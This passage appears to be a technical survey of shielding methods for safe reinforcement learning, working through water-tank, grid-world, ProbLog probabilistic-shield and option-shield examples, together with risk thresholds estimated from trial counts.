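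The shield therefore interferes "as little as possible" only relative to the abstraction, and false blocks are consistent with the theorem. If the real inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres a second, opening the valve at 94 litres can raise the water only to 98.5 litres. The shield still forbids it, because the abstraction allows for an inflow of 2 litres a second.

A shield of this kind forbids an action even if its chance of causing harm is one in a billion. Pranger and Könighofer's software can use a milder test if the model includes transition probabilities. For each action, it calculates the probability of eventually breaking the rule, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. It permits the action if this probability is at most a chosen threshold, such as 0.05. If no action passes, it permits the least risky ones. The threshold applies to each decision separately, so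 small risks can add up over many steps, as they do under a soft rule.

### What the agent can still learn

Many learning algorithms are proven to approach the best policy in a Markov decision process, given enough experience. A shield changes what the agent's actions do, but Alshiekh and colleagues argue that these proofs still apply, because the shield and the environment can be treated together as one new Markov decision process.

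Each state of the new process pairs a state of the environment with a state of the shield. A preemptive shield removes the forbidden actions from each combined state. A post-posed shield keeps them but gives them the effects of their replacements, so at level 95 with the valve closed, choosing "open" has the same effect as choosing "close". With either shield, the next combined state depends only on the current one and the agent's action, so the new process is a Markov decision process. Any algorithm that converges in every Markov decision process therefore converges in this one.

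The argument has two conditions. First, the agent must be able to see the state of the shield. If the tank is at level 50 and the valve closed one second ago, the shield would change "open" to "close", but if the valve had closed ten seconds ago, the shield would allow "open". An agent that saw only the water level would see the same action have different effects at the same level. This condition is unnecessary for rules that concern only the present state, such as "never touch a wall", if that state also shows the agent where it is in the abstraction. Second, when the shield chooses a replacement itself, it must use fixed probabilities, or the effects of an action would change during training.

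The result covers only algorithms that would converge without a shield. Algorithms that use deep neural networks generally have no proof that they converge, and policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly, can go wrong under a shield if their updates don't account for the shield.

Alshiekh and colleagues also use "optimal" in a narrower sense, to mean the policy with the highest expected return among those the learner considers. The shield leaves only policies that obey the rule, so the best of these can match the best unconstrained policy but never exceed it. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) note in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* that the best safe policy may have a lower return than unconstrained learning would achieve, for example where accepting a small risk would avoid a detour that reduces the return.

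Suppose a short route earns a reward of 0.9, except in one run in a thousand, when it ends in a crash and earns −1. Its expected return is about 0.898, while a safe detour earns 0.7. The best policy without a shield takes the short route. A shield forces the agent to take the detour, which lowers its expected return by about 0.2 per run. Whether that is a loss depends on how accurately −1 reflects the damage from a crash. If the real damage were equivalent to −1,000, the short route would be worth about −0.1, and the shield would have kept the agent from choosing the worse route because of a mistake in the reward.

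### The experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on simulated tasks, and each shield took at most a few seconds to compute. In one task, a robot on a nine-by-nine grid had to visit coloured regions in a set order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. The shielded agent learned faster, and only the unshielded agents ever had negative rewards. Raising the penalty for unsafe actions did not make up for the missing shield. The unshielded agent with the large penalty never reached the top score, while the shielded agent and the unshielded agent with the ordinary penalty both did.

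A second grid, fifteen squares by nine, had an opponent circling the centre. Four agents trained on it. Two ranked one action and two ranked three, and one agent in each pair received a penalty for rejected proposals. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty found the best path in the plotted training, which lasted about a hundred episodes. All four faced the same walls and opponent, and the best safe path would never have incurred a penalty, so in principle each could have found it. A proof of convergence does not establish how long learning takes, and here the way the agent handled rejected actions determined whether it learned the best path within those episodes.

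In the driving task, a car learned to circle a block clockwise without touching the walls. At each step it moved three pixels and turned by at most 7.5 degrees, and the shield's input was whether a wall lay within 60 pixels on any side. The car's tightest circle has a radius of about 23 pixels, so even this coarse signal leaves room to turn away. The car with a shield never crashed, while the car without one improved but was still crashing when training ended, after about 150 episodes.

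The water tank experiment tested the case the method was designed for, in which the safety rule was known in advance but the agent had to discover the energy use. The simulated energy use had several local minima, water levels that used less energy than neighbouring levels but not the least overall. Agents with and without a shield all found the best policy, but those with a shield found it much faster.

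The longer version of the work also includes the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine collects divers. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and kept it from surfacing without divers while it had enough oxygen. The submarine never broke these rules and scored about the same as without the shield. The agent's only input was the screen, but the shield read the oxygen level, depth and number of divers directly from the simulator. In the version published in 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues instead report results for a game like Pac-Man, in which the shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode onwards.

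In all these tasks, the shielded agents did at least as well as the others. However, the tests were not well suited to finding a drawback to shielding. Breaking the rule usually brought a penalty or ended the run, so the best policy without a shield was probably safe too, and the shield ruled out little of value. The models were also accurate, and in the grid worlds the abstraction described the environment exactly.

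### Why the replacing shield has to stay on

Alshiekh and colleagues advise against removing the shield after training and relying on the agent to behave well without it. This advice applies to the shield that replaces actions, whichever way the agent records rejected proposals.

If the agent receives a penalty for each rejected proposal, it learns to avoid many unsafe actions, but not necessarily all of them, because it may have met some situations rarely or never.

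If the agent instead credits the rejected action with the reward its replacement earned, it has no reason to avoid unsafe actions. Suppose the agent proposes "open" when the tank is at level 95. The shield closes the valve, the next second of heating uses little energy, and the agent records a good result for "open". The best policy under the shield may then include "open" at level 95, which is harmless while the shield is on. Without the shield, the valve would open for at least three seconds, and the water could reach 101 litres.

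### When the environment departs from the model

The proof of correctness assumes that the abstraction includes everything that can happen. In the game, the player who controls the valve wins if the level changes in a way the abstraction excludes. Without this convention, no shield could exist, because an opponent that could add 50 litres in a second would always win. But after such a change, every action leads to a position that counts as won, so the shield, as defined, permits every action from then on.

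Minimal interference makes the shield more sensitive to errors in the model, because it lets the agent go right up to the limit that the model implies. If the real inflow reaches 2.5 litres a second, opening the valve at level 93, which the shield allows, can add 7.5 litres and flood the tank. A designer can build in a margin by assuming 3 litres a second, which extends the ban to all levels above 90. But if the inflow never exceeds 2, the shield will then block more actions that would have been safe.

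Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, observe that shielding methods usually treat the abstraction as fixed and correct, and they tested what happens when it is wrong. One of their tasks is to control a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and must be off when there is methane, which it could ignite. The original model assumes that high water and methane never occur together. This was true during training, but in the test they sometimes occurred together, so the two rules contradicted each other and no action was permitted.

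Their own system watches for events that the model excludes. When one occurs, it pauses the agent, and a program loosens the violated assumption just enough to allow the event. If no shield can then satisfy the rules, the program loosens the rules as well. For the mine, it changed the first rule to "run the pump when the water is high, unless there is methane". The success rates in the table measure compliance with the repaired rules. A reward closer to zero is better.

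| controller | success in training | success in the test | reward in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| learner without a shield | 0 | 0 | −672 |
| learner with a fixed shield for both original rules | 1.00 | 0 | −747 |
| learner with a shield that the system repairs | 1.00 | 1.00 | −765 |
| learner trained with a constraint instead of a shield (CPO) | 1.00 | 0.01 | −780 |
| fixed controller for the repaired rules, no learning | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1,018 |

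A single false assumption took the fixed shield from full compliance to none. The constrained learner, which had no shield, did little better, so the problem is not limited to shields. The table also shows that obeying the rules reduced reward, since the learner without a shield got the most reward in the test. The repaired shield still replaced 19 per cent of the trained agent's actions in the test, which supports the advice to leave a shield on.

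The repair begins only after the excluded event has occurred, and Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees may already have lapsed by then. The program also chooses which rule gives way, and the mine's operators may not want to leave that choice to it.

The same researchers returned to Seaquest with a model in which oxygen falls by one unit per step. In the test, the oxygen began to fall twice as fast once it dropped to a certain level. A submarine that needs 20 steps to surface must start up with just over 20 units left at the old rate, but with about 40 at the new one. Shields built for the old rate succeeded in at most 1 per cent of cases. Both a shield built for the new rate and one that the system repaired during the run succeeded every time.

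In the 2018 version, Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their method, but argue that it is unavoidable because nobody can say which actions are safe without some idea of what they lead to. Building the model is hard. Pranger and Könighofer describe how a designer keeps only the features that matter to the safety rule and writes a function that translates each of the agent's observations into a state of the smaller model. For a family of grid worlds, their software generates the model from the program that defines the environment, so the two necessarily match, but a real water tank has no such program. Their software also has to list every state of the model, so it can handle only small models.

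Some researchers extend the proof from the abstraction to a more detailed model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* computes a shield on a finite abstraction and proves that, on the full model, an agent that has obeyed the shield so far can always keep obeying it. The full model is also written by hand and can be wrong in the same ways as the abstraction. Other designs learn the shield's model from data, which replaces a designer's assumption with a statistical estimate.

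### When the agent sees only part of the state

The tank's shield always receives the water level, but Carr and colleagues compute shields for agents that cannot observe their whole situation. In one of their mazes, the agent starts on one of four squares but cannot observe which, and each move takes it one or two squares. It can detect only whether it is on a trap, on the exit or on neither.

The shield keeps a list of every state the agent could be in. After each action, it replaces the list with every state that action could have led to from a state on the list, then deletes those that do not fit the new observation. It permits an action only if the action is safe from every state on the list. The method requires knowing which moves and observations are possible, but not how probable they are. Uncertainty makes the shield stricter. If the agent could be in either of two squares, and a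 step to the right is fatal from one of them, the shield forbids that step even when the agent is in the other.

The number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of states, so a maze with 65 states has, in principle, 2⁶⁵ − 1 lists, or about 37 billion billion. Computing a single shield took 18 seconds for that maze and 6,314 seconds for one with 257 states. With 401 states, the computation had not finished after 100,000 seconds. Carr and colleagues therefore divided the maze into four parts, computed a shield for each, and permitted only actions that all the shields allowed. This took 1,605 seconds for the largest maze.

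Across the four tasks, agents without a shield averaged 3,153 violations during training and 1,023 afterwards, while shielded agents had none. After training, shielded agents succeeded in 95 per cent of their runs, compared with 40 per cent for unshielded agents.

These results again depend on the model. Carr and colleagues state that a shielded agent may break the rule if the model's possible moves differ from the real ones. Moves that exist only in the model cause false blocks, but a real move that the model lacks can take the agent to a square that is not on the list. Errors about the sensors can also leave the agent's true state off the list. If a sensor gives a reading that is impossible in that state according to the model, the shield deletes the state, and from then on it may permit actions that are safe from the squares still listed but not from the agent's actual square.

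## Rules applied to uncertain sensor readings

A shield that permits an action only if it is safe from every possible state ignores how likely each state is. It forbids a step that might take the agent into lava, whether the chance of lava there is 1 in 1,000 or 999 in 1,000. Neural networks that interpret camera images usually attach a probability to each possibility, and Yang and colleagues designed a shield that uses these probabilities directly. Its core is a hand-written program that combines the learned probability of an obstacle in each direction with the learned policy's probability of choosing each action.

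### A program that contains probabilities

The program is written in the logic programming language ProbLog and consists of facts and clauses. The fact "0.8 :: obstacle(front)" means that an obstacle is in front with probability 0.8. A clause has a conclusion, followed by ":-", which means "if", and one or more conditions that must all hold. A number before a clause gives the probability that the conclusion follows when the conditions hold.

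AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023), a walk-through by Yang, uses the example of a car at a red light with another vehicle to its right. It gives three sensor readings and three rules. In slightly simplified notation, the first rule is "0.9 :: crash :- obstacle(front), accelerate", which means that if the car accelerates towards an obstacle in front, it crashes with probability 0.9. The other two rules have the same form.

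| direction | probability of an obstacle | risky action | probability of a crash if the obstacle is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| front | 0.8 | accelerate | 0.9 |
| left | 0.2 | turn left | 0.4 |
| right | 0.5 | turn right | 0.4 |

One clause treats the red light as an obstacle, and another defines "safe" as the absence of a crash. The program also represents the policy as a choice of exactly one of five actions, each with the probability that the policy network gives it.

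ProbLog calculates the probability of a conclusion by adding up the probabilities of all the possible worlds in which it follows. In each world, every fact is either true or false, and the world's probability is the product of the probabilities of those outcomes. The three sensor readings give eight worlds. The one with obstacles in front and on the right but not on the left has probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32.

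The probability on a clause works like one more uncertain fact. If the car accelerates, it crashes only if there is an obstacle in front (probability 0.8) and the car hits it (probability 0.9). The probability of a crash is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and accelerating is safe with probability 0.28. Turning left is safe with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.92, and turning right with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. No clause connects braking or doing nothing with a crash, so both count as safe with probability 1.

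The shield multiplies the learned probability of each action by its safety, then divides by the total:

π⁺(a|s) = P(safe|s,a) π(a|s) / P_π(safe|s).

| action | learned policy | probability of safety | product | shielded policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do nothing | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.17 |
| accelerate | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.140 | 0.24 |
| brake | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.17 |
| turn left | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.092 | 0.16 |
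| turn right | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.27 |
| total | 1.00 | | 0.592 | 1.00 (before rounding) |

The total, 0.592, is the probability that the car stays safe if it follows the learned policy without a shield. If every action were either certainly safe or certainly unsafe, this total would equal the allowed probability Z, and the formula would be the same as for a hard rule.

ProbLog treats separate facts as independent, which can mislead a careless rule writer. Suppose a maze has a single ghost, which is either directly to the agent's left or directly to its right, with equal probability. Two separate facts, each with probability 0.5, would imply a 0.25 chance that no ghost is next to the agent and a 0.25 chance that two are. The writer can avoid this by stating the two positions as alternatives, as the program does for the five actions.

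### A soft rule whose weight depends on the reading

By the program's own estimates, the shield reduces the probability of a crash from 0.408 to 0.237. Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is never less safe than the learned one by this measure. The improvement equals the variance of the actions' safety divided by their average safety, both weighted by the learned policy. In the example, that is 0.101/0.592 = 0.17. If all the actions are equally dangerous, the variance is zero and the shield changes nothing.

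The shield compares actions with one another instead of holding each to a fixed standard. Turning right has a one in five chance of ending in a crash, but its 0.8 chance of being safe is above the average of 0.592. The shield therefore raises the probability of turning right from 0.20 to 0.27, which makes it the most likely action.

Multiplying by 0.28 has the same effect as a soft rule of weight 1.27, since exp(−1.27) = 0.28, so training can outweigh it. If the learned policy gave "accelerate" a probability of 0.99 and "brake" 0.01, the shielded policy would still accelerate with probability 0.97. Even an obstacle detected with probability 1 would only lower the factor to 0.1, because the clause leaves a one in ten chance that accelerating is safe. The shield rules out an action completely only if the program gives it no chance of being safe, which requires a clause that leaves no such chance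 and a sensor reading of exactly 1. The sensor networks that Yang and colleagues trained end in a logistic function, which approaches 1 but never reaches it in exact arithmetic.

At this junction, a rejecting shield would be safer than the probabilistic one. It needs yes-or-no readings, so a designer might count any reading of 0.5 or more as an obstacle. The shield would then reject accelerating and turning right, and the other three actions would have a probability of one third each. On the same estimates, the chance of a crash would be 0.027, about a ninth of the chance under the probabilistic shield. But the rejecting shield would block a right turn that would usually be harmless. Rounding can also hide a danger. If the front sensor gave 0.49, the rejecting shield would let the car accelerate, at a 44 per cent risk of a crash, while the probabilistic shield would still make accelerating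 less likely.

### What rejection leaves out of learning

Yang and colleagues also object to how rejecting shields are usually combined with policy-gradient learning. The shield draws actions from the learned policy π until one passes. The learner then adjusts π as if the accepted action came directly from π, although it came from the shielded policy π⁺.

The logarithm of the shielding formula shows what is missing:

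log π⁺(a|s) = log π(a|s) + log P(safe|s,a) − log P_π(safe|s).

Policy-gradient methods adjust the network's weights along the gradient of the logarithm of an action's probability, written ∇, which is the direction that increases it fastest. They multiply this gradient by a measure of how well the action turned out. The safety of a given action doesn't depend on the policy network's weights, so the middle term drops out:

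∇ log π⁺(a|s) = ∇ log π(a|s) − ∇ log P_π(safe|s).

The learner behind a rejecting shield uses only ∇ log π(a|s) and omits the correction −∇ log P_π(safe|s).

The earlier red-light policy, which chooses "go" with probability 0.7, "slow" with 0.2 and "stop" with 0.1, shows the effect. A hard rule forbids "go". Suppose slowing earns a reward of 0.8, stopping earns 1, and the learner adjusts one score per action.

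| | go | slow | stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| learned policy | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| shielded policy | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| average change in score, correction omitted | −0.61 | +0.36 | +0.25 |
| average change in score, correction included | 0 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

Without the correction, the score for "slow" rises more than the score for "stop", although stopping brings a higher reward. The agent slows down twice as often as it stops, and each time the reward raises the score for "slow". Normally, reductions in that score after other actions would offset this advantage, but the learner calculates them as if the agent slowed down only one time in five.

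The learner also lowers the score for "go", an action it never took. If the network shares weights across situations, that change could make the car less likely to go at a green light. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) describes this kind of spillover in agents trained without a mask, where updates against invalid actions spread through shared features and suppress valid actions in other situations. If all the rewards were negative, the error would instead raise the score for "go", and the shield would reject more and more draws.

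How much this matters depends on the learning algorithm. Many algorithms subtract an estimate of the average return in the current state, here 0.87, so that only better-than-average results raise a score. If that estimate is exact, the missing correction averages out to zero, and both learners change their scores as in the last row. The omission does harm when the estimate is inaccurate or when the algorithm updates several times on the same batch of actions. In the second case, the algorithm has to compare new and old action probabilities, and it uses those of the wrong policy.

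Experiments with strategy games also gave mixed results. Huang and Ontañón tested "naive masking", in which a mask limits the agent's choices but the learning update ignores it. On their largest map, naively masked agents took 49 per cent of the training time to reach the target return, compared with 18 per cent for agents whose updates included the mask. The naively masked agents' final return was nearly as high, at 38.5 against 40, and on the smallest map it was higher. But their policies changed far more from one update to the next, which Huang and Ontañón saw as a risk for harder tasks. In *Gym-μRTS* (2021), which used the full game, agents whose updates included the mask did clearly better.

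The objection seems to contradict the proof by Alshiekh and colleagues that learning still converges under a shield, but that proof requires a learner that consistently solves the combined process of shield and environment. At the red light, the agent can do this by choosing only between "slow" and "stop" and updating the probabilities it actually used. It can also propose "go", let the shield replace that action, and record the result under "go".

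The proof and the objection are compatible because they concern different learners. The learner that Yang and colleagues criticise records the accepted action under the probability that action had before the shield acted, and discards the rejected proposals. Redrawing rejected actions also breaks the proof's condition that replacement probabilities stay fixed, because the replacements come from the learned policy, which changes throughout training.

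### A gradient for reward and a gradient for safety

Yang and colleagues replace π with π⁺ in the update, which restores the missing term. They can do this because the ProbLog program is differentiable, meaning they can calculate how a small change in any action's probability affects the result. The program also rates every action in each state, so the agent can learn from the danger of actions it never takes.

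They argue that with perfect safety information, the new update has the same form as the standard policy gradient and therefore converges to an optimal policy. The theorem they cite shows that the update follows the gradient of the expected return, but a neural network trained this way could still settle on a policy that small changes cannot improve, even if a very different policy would do better.

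With uncertain readings, correcting the update is not enough. The shielded car still accelerates at the junction about one time in four. If it gets away with this and earns a high reward, the update will make accelerating more likely. Yang and colleagues therefore add a safety loss, −log P_π⁺(safe|s), which is zero for a policy that is certainly safe and grows without limit as the probability of safety approaches zero. At the junction it is −ln 0.763 = 0.27. The complete update follows

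Ψ ∇ log π⁺(a|s) + α ∇ log P_π⁺(safe|s),

where Ψ measures how well the action turned out and α sets the weight of safety. (The published formula has a minus sign before α, which would make an agent that climbs this gradient less safe. The description of the loss implies a plus.)

The weight on safety, α, has to be chosen carefully. In tests with noisy sensors, values between 0.1 and 1 generally worked best. In the simplest task, raising α from 0 to 1 reduced violations from 0.29 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raising it further to 5 increased them to 0.50 and cut the return from 0.74 to 0.17.

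### The experiments

Yang and colleagues tested the method in three simulated domains, each in an easier and a harder version. In Stars, the agent collects stars on a grid with stationary fires. In Pacman, moving ghosts replace the fires. In Car Racing, a car has to follow a track without driving onto the grass. Every agent trained for 600,000 steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and each experiment used five random seeds. The agents with shields had identical sensors and rules.

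The table gives violations during training with perfect sensors, scaled separately for each task so that they run from 0 to 1.

| task | no shield | rejecting shield | probabilistic shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, exact moves | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stars, moves that sometimes slip | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Pacman, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Car Racing, smoother track | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
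| Car Racing, curlier track | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

Yang and colleagues report that violations were 50.2 per cent lower with the probabilistic shield than without a shield, and 25.7 per cent lower than with the rejecting shield. These figures appear to be percentage-point differences. On a 0-to-1 scale, the averages in the table are 0.78 without a shield, 0.58 with the rejecting shield and 0.34 with the probabilistic shield, so the differences are 44 and 24 points, close to the reported figures but not equal. The relative reductions would be 57 and 41 per cent.

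The agent with the probabilistic shield had a slightly higher average return than the other agents, though it did not do better in every task. On the smoother track, its return was 0.62, while the unshielded agent's was 0.77.

About four fifths of the advantage over the rejecting shield comes from Car Racing, where that shield was worse than no shield at all. Violations rose from 0.58 to 0.76, a relative increase of 31 per cent. Yang and colleagues put the increase at 18 per cent, which again matches the difference in percentage points.

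The rule is too simple for a moving car because it ignores speed. According to the program, the car will enter the grass if there is grass on exactly one side and the car either steers towards it or accelerates. Braking and coasting always count as safe. The rule therefore lets the car accelerate towards a bend as long as there is no grass beside it yet. By the time the sensors detect grass, the car's inertia may carry it off the track whatever it does. A shield like the one for the water tank would have worked backwards from the grass to find the speed at which the car could still turn.

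This explains why the rule failed to prevent violations, but not why it added to them. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent has to take slightly unsafe actions to learn when its sensors give too little information, and that the rejecting shield prevented this. One result with noisy sensors supports them. When they let the rejecting shield accept any action half the time, violations on the smoother track fell from 0.82 to 0.47.

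But greater freedom to take risks can't explain the probabilistic shield's success with perfect sensors. When every reading is 0 or 1, both shields forbid the same actions in this domain, so the difference must come from how the agents learn.

Tests with one part of the update removed suggest that the safety loss prevented more violations than the shield in Car Racing. With perfect sensors, agents trained with only the loss averaged 0.17 violations, compared with 0.45 for agents with only the shield and 0.19 for agents with both. The same incomplete rule therefore worked well as advice during training but much less well as a prohibition. In Stars and Pacman, however, agents with only the shield had fewer violations than agents with only the loss.

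Adding the loss changed the Car Racing results, even though it should have no effect with perfect sensors. The shielded policy is then certainly safe by the program's standards, so the loss should be zero. Calculating the loss on the unshielded policy could produce the difference, but the published definition uses the shielded one. Chance may also explain some of the difference, since there were only five runs per track.

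The experiments provide less evidence about uncertain readings, the problem the probabilistic shield was designed for. The noisy sensors were more than 99 per cent accurate on 100 test images, so there was little noise. The shield's reported advantage over the rejecting shield was 24.5 per cent with noisy sensors, about the same as the 25.7 per cent with perfect ones. If most of the benefit came from using probabilities instead of rounded readings, the advantage should have grown with the noise. In the easier version of Stars, where the rule covers every danger, the rejecting shield still had 0.00 violations with noisy sensors, while the probabilistic shield had 0.01, or about 150 violations on that task's scale.

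### The cost of looking further ahead

A rule writer could deal with moving dangers by writing rules that cover several steps. For Pacman, Yang and colleagues wrote clauses for where a ghost could move next and where the agent would be. In their two-step program, a ghost can reach any neighbouring square and the agent stands still after its first move. The shield can therefore mark down a move even when the agent could easily have escaped the ghost afterwards.

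Before training, software compiles the program into a circuit of additions and multiplications. The agent reuses this circuit in every state, with new probabilities as inputs. The time for one calculation is proportional to the size of the circuit, which can grow exponentially with the size of the program.

| steps ahead | sensors | circuit size | compilation (seconds) | evaluation (seconds) | return | violations |
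|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 1.70 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 15.94 | 27.39 | – | – |

The second step brought the largest gain in safety, and the third brought a smaller one. There are no training results for four steps. At 27 seconds per evaluation, running one evaluation for each of 600,000 training steps would take about 190 days.

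### Learning the safety of a whole manoeuvre

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, keep the one-step program and let the agent learn the later consequences. Their agent chooses between options, which are short routines such as "drive to the next junction on the left". Each option has its own way of choosing actions and a condition for stopping. The shield multiplies each option's probability by the probability that the whole routine will be safe, then renormalises, as it did with single actions.

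The safety of an option is the average, over the ways it could unfold, of the product of its steps' safety. Ten steps that are each 99 per cent safe give 0.90. This calculation has a recursive form:

P(safe|s,o) = average of P(safe|s,a) × [β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) P(safe|s′,o)],

where o is the option, s′ is the next state and β(s′) is the probability that the option ends there. If it ends, only the current step counts. If it continues, the safety of the rest multiplies that of the current step. Ascari and colleagues prove that, when no option can last longer than N steps, repeating this calculation reaches the one correct answer after at most N rounds, whatever the starting values.

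An exact calculation would require the environment's transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't have, so a second network, the safety critic, learns to estimate the values from observed moves. Suppose the critic's estimate for an option is 0.9. The agent takes a step that the program scores as 0.95 safe and, with the option still running, reaches a state where the critic's estimate for the remainder is 0.8. The target for the first estimate is then 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. Moving a tenth of the way from 0.9 to 0.76 lowers the estimate to 0.886. The proof covers only the exact calculation, so it doesn't guarantee that the critic's estimates are right.

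The tests took place in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid, with ten seeds and 500,000 steps per run. The agent had to reach a goal, but during school hours pedestrians stood on the shortest route. To imitate inertia, the smaller map made the agent repeat its previous move with probability 0.3, whatever it had chosen. A one-step rule can't prevent every accident there, because an agent that approaches the pedestrians and then tries to turn away may keep going straight.

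Ascari and colleagues compared the option shield with the one-step probabilistic shield on this map. The option shield led to 75 per cent fewer violations when the critic learned alongside the policy, and 98 per cent fewer when the critic was trained beforehand. The 75 per cent figure is probably the fairer comparison, since the pretrained critic had already learned from earlier runs. All the agents learned a nearly optimal route.

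On the larger map, the agent with the one-step shield also committed few violations, but it never learned to reach the goal. The agent that chose single actions without a shield failed too, so both probably failed because a distant goal is hard to find one square at a time. Among agents that chose options, the shield with a critic that learned during training reduced violations by 87 per cent compared with no safety mechanism.

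The tests assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors, so they show that the method can handle uncertain movement, but they did not test uncertain perception. With real sensors, multiplying the safety of successive steps could underestimate how safe a route is, because it treats the risks at each step as independent. If all ten steps of an option depend on the same doubtful reading, and that reading makes each step 90 per cent safe, the whole route is also 90 per cent safe. Multiplying would put it at 35 per cent, and the shield would steer the agent away from a route that is usually harmless.

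## Rules that rest on learned estimates of risk

Designers can write a rule without knowing the numbers needed to apply it, such as "the chance of ever falling into the lava must stay below δ." To enforce this rule, a shield needs the transition probabilities, which determine how risky each action is. If the designers do not know these probabilities, someone has to estimate them by trying the actions and counting the outcomes, but the shield may block the actions that lack data.

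### Risk thresholds in a known world

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues computed a shield from a model with transition probabilities. The shield calculates each action's risk on the assumption that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, and permits the action if that risk is at most a chosen multiple of the safest action's risk. If the safest action has a risk of 0.02 and the multiple is 2, the shield permits any action with a risk of up to 0.04. Because the limit is relative, the shield always permits at least one action, even where every action is dangerous. The team published a later version, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, in 2020.

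In a test on Pac-Man, researchers recorded how the ghosts moved in small mazes and treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. Because errors in such a model accumulate over time, the shield estimated risk only ten steps ahead. With one ghost, the agent won 84 per cent of its training games, compared with 4 per cent without a shield. With three ghosts, it won only 7 per cent, because ten steps were too few for it to avoid being encircled.

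Pranger and Könighofer use an absolute threshold, δ, and test how it affects behaviour in their lava grid. The agent has to cross slippery tiles to reach a goal. On each tile it slips with probability 0.1, either north or south depending on the tile's tilt. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. The shield's model contains the exact slip probability. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents with δ = 0.01, with δ = 0.001 and without a shield, five times each.

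The shield kept the agent a minimum distance from the lava, and that distance depended on the risk threshold δ. Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent is back on firm ground as soon as one step goes as planned, so it falls in only if it slips at every step on the way to the lava. Its risk is then 0.1 when it is one slip away, 0.01 at two slips and 0.001 at three. The agent therefore has to stay at least two slips away when δ = 0.01, and at least three when δ = 0.001.

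Both shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it kept falling in throughout training.

These distances are right only if the slip probability is right. If the tiles were twice as slippery as the model assumed, the risk would be 0.04 at two slips away, four times the limit, and 0.008 at three slips away, eight times the limit. An error in the slip probability causes a larger relative error in the risk when the shield's calculation covers more slips.

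### Building a shield from counts

When the probabilities are unknown, a cautious shield can be built from data in four steps.

1. Count the outcomes. For each action in each state, record how often each next state followed. Suppose the agent slipped on 10 of 100 steps.
2. Put an interval around each frequency. A common choice is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which contains every probability that would not make the observed count surprisingly high or low. For 10 slips in 100 steps, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.05 to 0.18.
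3. Compute the worst-case risk. Work backwards from the accident, as for the water tank, and give each outcome the most harmful probability that its interval allows, while keeping the total at one. With a slip probability of 0.176, the unrounded upper end, the risk is 0.031 two slips from the lava and 0.0055 three slips from it.
4. Block every action whose worst-case risk exceeds δ.

With δ = 0.01, the agent now has to stay three slips away instead of two, and with δ = 0.001, four instead of three. The tiles are no more slippery than before, but a hundred steps are too few to show that.

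### Why 299 trials may never happen

Showing that an accident is rare takes many trials. If an action causes an accident with probability p, the chance of n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. For the bound to be below 1 per cent, 0.99ⁿ must be less than 0.05, which requires at least 299 accident-free trials.

| trials without an accident | 95% upper bound on the risk |
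|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

A single accident raises the number of trials required from 299 to 473. An action whose true risk is 0.5 per cent, half the limit, is acceptable but has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 trials without an accident.

A shield also relies on many intervals at once. A standard way to be 95 per cent confident that 1,000 intervals are all correct is to divide the 5 per cent chance of error equally among them. With two-sided intervals, a single action then needs 1,055 trials without an accident.

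If a shield uses the upper bound and starts with no data, it may never get those trials. The bound for an untried action is 100 per cent, so the shield blocks it. The agent then never tries the action, so the bound stays at 100 per cent. Trials could still change this estimate, unlike a belief held with certainty, but the shield prevents them. Even a harmless action can therefore remain blocked for ever.

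### Three sources of evidence

Three recent methods obtain the missing trials in different ways. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) recomputes the shield as the agent trains. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* collects its data in a simulator before training. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives the agent a risk budget.

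| | adaptive shield | robust shield | ProSh |
|---|---|---|---|
| needed beforehand | a list of possible transitions | a simulator, and either a list of possible transitions or the smallest probability any of them can have | no model or simulator |
| source of the trials | training, including random actions that ignore the shield | the simulator | training within the budget |
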